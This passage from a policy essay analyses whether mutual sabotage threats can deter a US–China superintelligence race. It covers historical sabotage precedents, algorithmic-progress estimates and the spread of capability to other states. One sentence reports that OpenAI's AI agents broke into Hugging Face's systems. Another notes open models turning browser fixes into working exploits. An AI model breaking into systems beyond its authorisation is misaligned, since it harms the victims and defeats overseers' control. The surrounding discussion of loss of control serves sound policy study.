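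Whether delay is enough depends on what the saboteur wants. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States in AI. If China delayed the leading American project by six months and kept working on its own, it might catch up and no longer need to fear domination. Sabotage could then succeed even if the Americans still finished their project, six months late.

The Americans would probably respond by sabotaging China's project, and the gap might open again. The result could resemble the stalemate in the war games, with both sides slower and neither clearly ahead. This would protect the balance of power better than Abecassis's argument suggests. But each state would still be approaching superintelligence, so a state worried about loss of control would have gained only a few months.

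### Would a government carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney find MAIM worse than nuclear deterrence in nearly every respect. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI development has no equivalent event. A nuclear power can be almost sure that its retaliation would do terrible damage, whereas sabotaging an AI project might fail. Sabotage might also provoke the war that the saboteur hoped to avoid, so the target can deter the saboteur in turn.

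They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague redlines can deter. But the threat also makes MAIM less believable, because a Chinese leader considering a cyberattack on American data centres would have to wonder whether the policy covered it.

Current norms also work against the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating some AI training as an act of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but the idea came to seem sensible only after two atomic bombings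 and a long arms race.

In 2026, Mazarr saw little sign of such a change. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney thinks a war over Taiwan could change this quickly, because an attack on a data centre would seem less shocking if the two countries were already fighting.

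Delaney is one of the few participants in the debate to estimate probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

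These are one researcher's guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising all three to 80% would give about 51%. More importantly, Delaney's estimate concerns a slowdown of at least six months, and he treats whether a standoff would last for years as a separate question. A standoff would have to last much longer than six months to give states time to build a system of inspections.

### Repeated attacks

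Sabotage that works once may work less well the second time. A victim can repair the flaw that let the hackers in, search for other intruders and move its most important work elsewhere. Barnett and Scher say each side could strengthen its defences until no usable methods of sabotage remain, which would make the standoff unstable in the long run.

Repeated sabotage can delay a project far less if each attack is less effective than the last. If an attack every six months set a project back by six months each time, the project would never finish. But if the first attack delayed it by six months and each later attack by half as much as the one before, the delays would add up to less than twelve months, however many attacks there were. A project that needed two years of work would then take less than three.

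Attackers learn too, so their methods need not lose effectiveness so steadily. A state with better AI might find new weaknesses faster than its rival could repair the old ones. Either side could gain the advantage, and it might change hands several times during a standoff.

A determined government could also make its AI projects much harder to damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres, move training to other sites, spread it across many locations or put it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on such measures being expensive and slow. That is a good reason to expect the projects to stay vulnerable for some years, but a much weaker one over twenty years.

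Some strategists want the United States to start protecting its AI from attack now. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making American AI more resilient, partly to keep a conflict from interrupting its progress. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the system, hardening the rest and keeping spares, along with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects.

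During the Cold War, the superpowers protected their missiles so that neither could gain by striking first, and Mazarr wants attacking AI projects to be equally unrewarding. But protecting missiles preserved each side's ability to retaliate, while protecting an AI project could let its owner escape retaliation altogether. This difference may not matter much if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will come gradually. If a sudden lead is possible, his policy would leave China relying on an American promise, and Hendrycks and Khoja would expect China to panic.

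MAIM requires large AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, but ordinary military caution and some expert advice in Washington favour protecting them. A government could protect its projects for purely defensive reasons and so weaken and shorten the standoff without ever deciding to leave it.

### What sabotage did to weapons programmes

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before, which gives some evidence of how long an attack can delay one. Barnett and Scher list the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. The results vary. Germany never built a bomb, but its government had also given the project a low priority. North Korea has built nuclear weapons, and Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the country shows no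 interest in slowing its work on missiles that could carry them.

#### Iraq

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite much waste and confusion, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

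The strike on Osirak therefore gained Israel time but made Iraq's later programme harder to see. In the inequality, both Iraq's breakout time and Israel's detection time grew longer. Sabotaging a rival's AI project might likewise delay the rival but push it to move its next project somewhere less conspicuous.

#### Iran

Stuxnet damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. American officials later told the *New York Times* that the cyber campaign had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Other experts were sceptical, since Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Experts disagreed about the attack's effect even though they had access to the damaged plant's output.

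The same thing happened after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. Within two weeks, the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years, probably closer to two. The second estimate was several times the first, though both came from the same department.

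In 2026, Perry World House judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had so far not succeeded. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its enemies were able to attack it more than once. Attacking China or the United States would be much more dangerous.

The disagreement over the delay matters for a standoff because a saboteur has to know when to strike again. If its analysts think an attack set the rival back two years when it was really four months, the rival may finish before they check again. Damage from a cyberattack on an AI project would be even harder to assess than damage from a bombing, since the victim could secretly restore its work from a copy.

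#### Where the comparison fails

AI projects differ from nuclear programmes in ways that help both sides. A country trying to build a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and if it loses its supply it has to make or buy more. An AI developer can keep copies of its models and methods in several places, so an attack that destroys a building may destroy very little of what its researchers have learned. The developer also needs large numbers of chips, but companies make those by the million for ordinary customers, and a government could requisition some.

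A short delay harms an AI developer more than a nuclear programme. Iraq's bomb would have been nearly as valuable to it in 1995 as in 1991. A laboratory that lost two years while its competitors kept working would probably fall far behind, and much of its equipment would be out of date. This is the best reason to think that sabotage could deter a bid for AI dominance even though it has rarely ended a nuclear programme. This reasoning applies only while there is a competitor to overtake the victim. If every leading project has stopped, a state that restarts in secret can lose two years to sabotage and still be first.

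## How fast do cheaper computing and better algorithms weaken the standoff?

Rivals can threaten to sabotage AI projects today mainly because the leading projects are so large. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers often use as a unit of measurement. It also estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A rival can watch the construction and plan how to disable the site. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could limit who else built a bomb.

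Barnett and Scher warn that four trends could make AI projects harder to detect or sabotage. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Chips are delivering more computation per dollar. New techniques let developers spread one training run over many sites. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or give it more computing power while it works on a problem.

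The size of a training run affects how much warning rivals get. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. As a rough estimate, if training uses 40% of that, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly ten months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 1,000 chips for a month, and the largest data centre could hold 1,500 such runs at once. A developer would not need a new building for the smaller run, so its rivals would lose the two years of warning that construction gives them.

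Very large data centres also make it harder to respond in time. On the same assumptions, the largest one could finish the 10²⁷ run in about nineteen days, while a government might need months to detect it and act.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the required compute falls each year. At 3x a year, a capability that takes 900 units of compute today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

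The 3x figure, which was standard for some time, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, looking only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate is much less certain than its frequent use suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter article that collects the published estimates, gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, calculated with updated data.

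Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x a year. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, often become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

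*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

*k* measures how much extra compute increases capability, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Models within a generation of Meta's Llama family differ in compute but share methods and data, so *k* can be estimated by comparing them. Across three generations, the average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

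The result depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies *k*. Llama 2 gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, drew a line through those that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell by 16x a year on the median line, and by 57x on an average weighted by his own judgement, which he rounded to 60x.

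Some of Scher's lines rest on only two or three models, and the slopes range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable. Even so, their forecasts for the following year were close. The commenter predicted about 13x, and Scher predicted 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2x and 200x.

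### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different years and different kinds of improvement. The 3x estimate only covers progress up to 2023 and leaves out post-training, the later stages of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Scher's estimates include post-training and cover the years when reasoning models appeared.

His figures also include distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. A developer that already has the larger model does save this compute, but the 3% excludes the compute needed to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress if developers train newer models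 specifically to do well on the tests.

The article weighs the published estimates and gives a guess of 10x progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but notes that the guess might be different on another day. A simple comparison suggests a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on a general-knowledge benchmark.

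Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how quickly someone could build the first superintelligence, because as long as the standoff works, there is none to distil or imitate. The rates of 3x to 10x therefore seem more relevant to a state attempting a breakout. But if the leaders had stopped just short of the redline, other developers could copy them up to that point, so the faster catch-up rates could apply to most of the distance.

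### When would a dangerous project become small?

Let *C*₀ be the compute a dangerous project needs today, *C*₁ the size below which rivals would probably miss it, and *g* the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. After *t* years the project needs *C*₀/*g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *C*₁ and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln(*g*)

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the table's starting points are only illustrative. The table uses 10²⁴ FLOP for *C*₁. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above that size and monitoring those above 10²² FLOP.

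| Yearly progress | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP from 10²⁶ | From 10²⁷ | From 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (2012–2023 estimate) | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 10x (Epoch AI) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 16x (MIRI, median) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60x (MIRI, weighted) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

At 3x to 10x a year, a project that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need less than the limit in about three to six years. That fits Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that deterrence would last "for some years", but with little time to spare. Ho and colleagues' range of 1x to 50x is much less helpful, since it allows anything from less than two years to never.

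If the project needs ten times as much compute as assumed, the wait grows by only about two years at 3x a year and about seven months at 60x. If rivals could reliably detect smaller runs, down to 10²² FLOP, they would gain another 4.2 years at 3x but only 1.1 years at 60x.

The standoff would weaken gradually rather than collapse on the day a project crossed the limit. As projects shrank, they would take longer to detect, while breakouts would take less time, so the margin between detection and breakout would narrow each year. Detection would also depend on the rival, which might still catch a small project if it had good spies inside the laboratory, or miss a large one if it was careless.

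### Cheaper and more plentiful chips

The formula counts operations, so cheaper chips don't change its result, but they do lower the cost of a secret project. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the computing power that a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the doubling about every two years that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports for 2006 to 2021.

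If algorithms improve by 3x a year and chips by 1.49x, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A project would become a thousand times cheaper in 4.6 years, compared with 6.3 from better algorithms alone. If algorithms instead improve by 6x a year, the same gains in chips shorten the wait from 3.9 years to 3.2. Most of the saving comes from algorithms, so states that controlled only the price or supply of chips would not address the faster trend.

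Much of the gain in hardware comes from more powerful chips, so the same run fits into fewer machines. There are also many more chips to keep track of. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Three more years at that rate would make quarterly sales about sixteen times as large. A government diverting the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would then need only about a sixteenth of the share of quarterly sales that it would need today.

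### Training spread over many sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange results almost constantly, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Distributed low-communication training methods, such as DiLoCo, let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining their results, so developers can use slower connections between distant buildings.

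Barnett (2025) briefly discusses these methods in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, naming DiLoCo and the methods behind the INTELLECT-1 model. He warns that progress in this area could seriously weaken rules that limit large training runs. He leaves the resources needed to develop such methods as a question for future work.

Spreading out a project makes it harder to bomb. If a developer divided 100,000 chips evenly among a hundred sites, destroying one site would remove only 1% of them. But the developer would still have to buy and power all 100,000 chips, and a rival could look for the purchases. The sites would also have to run compatible software and keep exchanging results, so a hacker who got into one might be able to damage the whole run.

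Algorithmic progress would make distributed training less necessary over time. After three years of progress at 6x per year, the run that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 460, which would fit easily in one building. Distributed training therefore threatens the standoff most in its early years, when a breakout would still take a very large number of chips.

### Improvements after training

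A limit on training runs also does not cover what developers do with a finished model. In its collection of estimates, Epoch AI cites a finding by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. It also cites an estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their improvement comes from extra computing at run time.

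The 3x estimate doesn't include gains made after training. At that rate, a single tenfold gain of this kind would make the dates in the table 2.1 years earlier. Subtracting the same amount from the dates based on faster estimates would count some progress twice, because those estimates already include some post-training gains.

Running AI models is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. At those rates, a job that costs $1 million today would cost between $1,000 and $8,000 in three years. Even $1 million might not be much of an obstacle for someone who wanted an AI system to design one terrible weapon.

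An intelligence recursion would be harder to hide, because it needs many AI systems doing research continuously. The 100,000 fast-working copies in Hendrycks's example would need many chips even if the original model had been cheap to train. Rivals would still have a large target to attack, if they could tell it apart from an ordinary AI service.

### Large developers benefit too

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily let everyone catch up with the leaders. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls. In their example, training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, where every developer, including the leaders, can get better results from the same budget.

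Suppose one developer spends $1 billion and another spends $10 million, and training then becomes a hundred times more efficient. The smaller developer can now match the larger one's earlier model, but the larger one can train a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover dangerous capabilities first, and hope these developers will use the lead to prepare defences. In practice the gap may be wider, because the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret.

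The performance effect helps leaders less when there is a limit on how good a system can usefully become. Pilz and colleagues note that software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have had almost no room to improve while others caught up. A standoff creates a similar limit. The leading states stop at the redline and cannot use further efficiency gains to go past it, while other developers use the same gains to approach it. Leaders therefore benefit less from the performance effect as the standoff restrains them more effectively.

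A state with more computing power could still run more AI systems below the redline, including systems that search for secret projects or defend its networks. This might offset part of the loss in visibility, although nobody has estimated how much.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table is based on the assumption that improvements in methods help small projects as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They removed improvements from a small modern language model to measure how much each had contributed to training efficiency. Most of the improvements they tested had raised efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together had raised it less than tenfold.

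They then compared Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. To reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach a harder level it needed 29 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 2023 compute levels and estimate a total gain of about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only about 20x.

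At 2.1x a year, the fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take 9.3 years. The 2.1x estimate assumes that developers keep using more compute, and frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If redlines stopped that growth, the fall could take longer, because they would also stop the part of algorithmic progress that comes from using the same methods on a larger scale.

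There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the 2023 figures are extrapolations far beyond that size. Second, 10²⁴ FLOP is nearly eighty times the compute used for those figures, so a developer who stayed under the limit would still get almost all the benefit of Transformers. Scale would protect the standoff only if the next important improvements needed even larger runs.

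An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what that could look like. In the usual model, capability equals the quality of the algorithms *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. The appendix offers an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times greater. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* also increases. If capability works this way, even brilliant automated researchers could not get much more out of a small data centre.

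But the appendix suggests another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they had growing amounts of compute and were looking for ways to use it. If a standoff kept training runs small, researchers would have a strong reason to look for different methods.

### Would research continue during a standoff?

Much algorithmic progress would probably continue even if compute were limited. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

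His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing an idea on large models, so the research took more compute than they show. Counting innovations also treats them as equally important. The original Transformer experiments took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips, yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress since 2012 to the Transformer. Its full value became clear only when others trained much larger models. Under a standoff, researchers could keep inventing things with little compute but might be unable to tell which of their ideas mattered.

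Barnett found that the compute used to develop algorithmic innovations was growing about 2.5x a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. A strict limit on compute would then hinder research much more than it would have in the past, unless researchers learned to use less.

Even a modest slowdown could make a large difference. Suppose progress starts at 3x a year and the logarithm of that rate shrinks by a fifth every year, giving 3x, then 2.4x, then 2x. The total saving would never exceed 243x, so the illustrative project would never get down to 10²⁴ FLOP. If progress started at 6x and slowed in the same way, the project would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 6.6 years, compared with 3.9 without the slowdown.

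MAIM by itself would do little to cause such a slowdown, because it does not target ordinary research. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build more chip factories at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off their supply. That may be sensible for each state, but it would increase the number of chips that could be hidden. No one could take back research that is already public, and developers could keep combining published ideas for years.

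Better training data might be another way around a shortage of compute. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from data that developers have filtered, improved or produced with other models. It notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which this explanation fits better than scale does.

AI systems could speed up all of this work. The newsletter article describes the return on research effort as the main uncertainty. AI systems that improve their own methods could set off an accelerating loop if doubling all the research done so far would more than double training efficiency, but the loop would fade if efficiency would less than double. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Correcting them for faster recent progress makes acceleration look more likely, while correcting for gains that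 depend on scale makes it look less likely.

The article leans towards the view that a shortage of compute would hold the loop back, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make training something like 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that rate, the thousandfold fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about seven months. Even without crossing the redline, human researchers who used AI for most of their work could speed up progress well beyond its historical rate.

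States that wanted to slow algorithmic progress would have to restrict research itself. Scher and colleagues propose legal bans, interviews and whistleblower protection, because a researcher can develop a good idea on eight chips, without a data centre worth attacking.

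## What happens when states outside the standoff catch up?

MAIM is mostly a theory about the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, states outside the standoff will be able to afford projects that only those two can afford now, and some could reach dangerous capabilities. The threats that restrain the United States and China may not restrain such a state. Foreign intelligence services may not watch it closely, and it may have no enemy willing to attack its data centres. Its leaders may also accept risks that Washington and Beijing would refuse, especially if they think they are losing anyway.

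### Latecomers, allies and saboteurs

In a standoff the leaders stop at the redline, and some outside states would reach it later. A country five years behind could get there in about five years at the leaders' old pace, or sooner if it copied published work. Catching up would be harder if the leaders kept going. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) describes that case and gives middle powers, countries well below the two superpowers in strength, only a slim chance in a race to superintelligence. In its model the best AI also improves AI fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Forethought, a research organisation, also describes a world in which the leaders keep going, and thinks it would be very hard for middle powers to catch up with the United States.

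Other states have a great power's protection. Chatham House, a British research institute, gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up its hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and a large investment in data centres. The United States could probably stop a dangerous Emirati project without sabotage, by cutting off its chips and models. China could not cut off these supplies, and attacking the data centres would risk war with the United States. China might also suspect the Americans of using an ally's territory for work they had agreed not to do at home.

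Allies could also start their own frontier project. In a podcast episode recorded in June 2026, Tom Reed's guest estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. He thought the G7 countries could afford it without the United States but probably wouldn't try. Their treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case, and the Americans could pressure them to abandon it.

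A state with no hope of building superintelligence can still threaten states that might build it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Sabotage is worth less to Russia than to China because a delay helps most when the saboteur has its own project that can use the time. China might still choose war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to win the race, for seeming to assume that China would not start a preventive war to stop it.

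Amadori and colleagues think such a war is likely if AI research is highly predictable or highly visible, because the states that are behind can see that they must attack now or lose everything. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, who want more visibility. The two views are compatible if states that can see a dangerous project also have some limited way to stop it. A state that can see the project but can stop it only with its army or nuclear weapons is in a much more dangerous position.

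Forethought advises middle powers that have nuclear weapons to keep them, since they improve a country's bargaining position even if it never uses them. But a nuclear threat is badly suited to stopping an AI project, because it has no mild first step and few leaders could credibly threaten national suicide over research whose progress they could not measure. Forethought also mentions the idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, which would let weaker states make a smaller threat. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can already threaten to withhold chips or the equipment that makes them, though this would probably work only until the great powers had built their own supply chains.

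### Every new state adds more pairs

Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two states make one pair, five make 10 and nine make 36. The two states in each pair watch each other.

False alarms become more frequent as more states watch each other. The table compares a world in which every state watches every other with one in which two great powers watch each other and everybody else. It uses the 5% yearly false-alarm rate assumed earlier and treats each watching relationship as independent.

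| States | Pairs | All watch all: relationships | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet year | Two powers watch all: relationships | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 64% | 8 | 34% |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 98% | 16 | 56% |

A standoff among nine states would face a false alarm almost every year, compared with about one year in ten for a standoff between two. Most false alarms would not lead to an attack, and not every small country would run intelligence services aimed at the other eight.

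### Could two powers police everyone else?

One capable rival can be enough to restrain a project, so counting pairs of states overstates the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state must expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable. On this view, each new state adds another possible saboteur as well as another possible danger. If four rivals each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a project in time, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. The United States and China together might therefore be able to restrain every other country, even if none of those countries could restrain anyone.

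The two powers would police other states much better together. Suppose each detects 90% of real breakouts, as in the earlier example, and they are watching seven other states. If either power attacks on its own evidence, they miss only 1% of breakouts, but in a year with no breakouts there is a 51% chance of at least one mistaken attack. If they attack only when both see a threat, that chance falls to about 2%, but they miss 19% of breakouts. Joint action would prevent most mistaken attacks, but it would also give each power a veto, which it could use to protect friendly states.

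Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China reached an agreement, they could bring other AI developers into it or suppress those developers' work enough that it posed no threat. Where they needed stronger incentives, the two countries could use ordinary tools such as economic sanctions.

The Cold War gives mixed evidence about whether rivals can keep working together to stop other states from catching up. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to stop China's nuclear programme, but at different times. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, and he showed no interest. China tested a bomb the next year. In 1969, after the Soviet Union and China had fallen out, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and this time the Americans were opposed.

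The United States and the Soviet Union did better with South Africa. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted apparent preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from Western governments helped prevent the test. But South Africa then built six bombs in secret.

Joint policing by the United States and China seems most likely to work against a small country that neither power values. It would be much harder against Israel, Pakistan or France, which have nuclear weapons and powerful allies. It would also depend on relations between the two powers. A crisis over Taiwan could end their cooperation within a week, and an outside state might use that opportunity to begin the AI development they had been preventing.

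### How far behind are the others?

The best available measurements compare models rather than states. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. A country that cannot train a frontier model can still run an open-weight one, so the delay before open-weight models match the best closed models shows how soon a capability becomes available to almost everyone.

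In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this delay at about four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the delay is six months. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

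*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at cyberattack skills. It found that the best open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. These networks had no active defenders, and AISI says its results cannot be applied to other capabilities. AISI also does not claim to know whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

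The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, criticises both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in simple standard setups instead of the software that developers train them to use. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

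These estimates differ by a few months, but all are under a year, so the difference matters little to a standoff meant to last for years. If the leading states stopped at a redline and other developers kept releasing open models, nearly everyone could have models close to that line by the following year. The delay could grow if the leaders kept their best models secret, as they probably would in a standoff.

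The leading open models come from Chinese companies, and China is inside the standoff, so this evidence doesn't show that France or Brazil is six months behind the United States. A state trying to train such a model itself, without Chinese help, would probably be much further behind.

### What published weights do to the threat

Before a developer publishes a model, a rival can sabotage it by corrupting the training run or destroying the data centre. After publication there may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries, and attacking the original project accomplishes nothing. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The threat of sabotage therefore has to work before release, which may leave a rival very little time if the developer trains and publishes quickly.

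Publishing could also remove one motive for sabotage, the fear of domination, because a state that gives its best model to everybody is unlikely to dominate them with it. But publishing would increase the risks of misuse and loss of control.

Models below the redline can also upset the balance. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Such a model could help a state with a weak AI programme sabotage a strong one, which supports the argument that any rival can stop a project. It could also help criminals, which might make it even harder for a victim to work out who had attacked it.

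Published models help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the software company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk so far do not cover open ones, according to the same article.

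A state with a model's weights would still need chips to reach superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, and governments can track chips much more easily than files.

### Tracking chips and guarding weights

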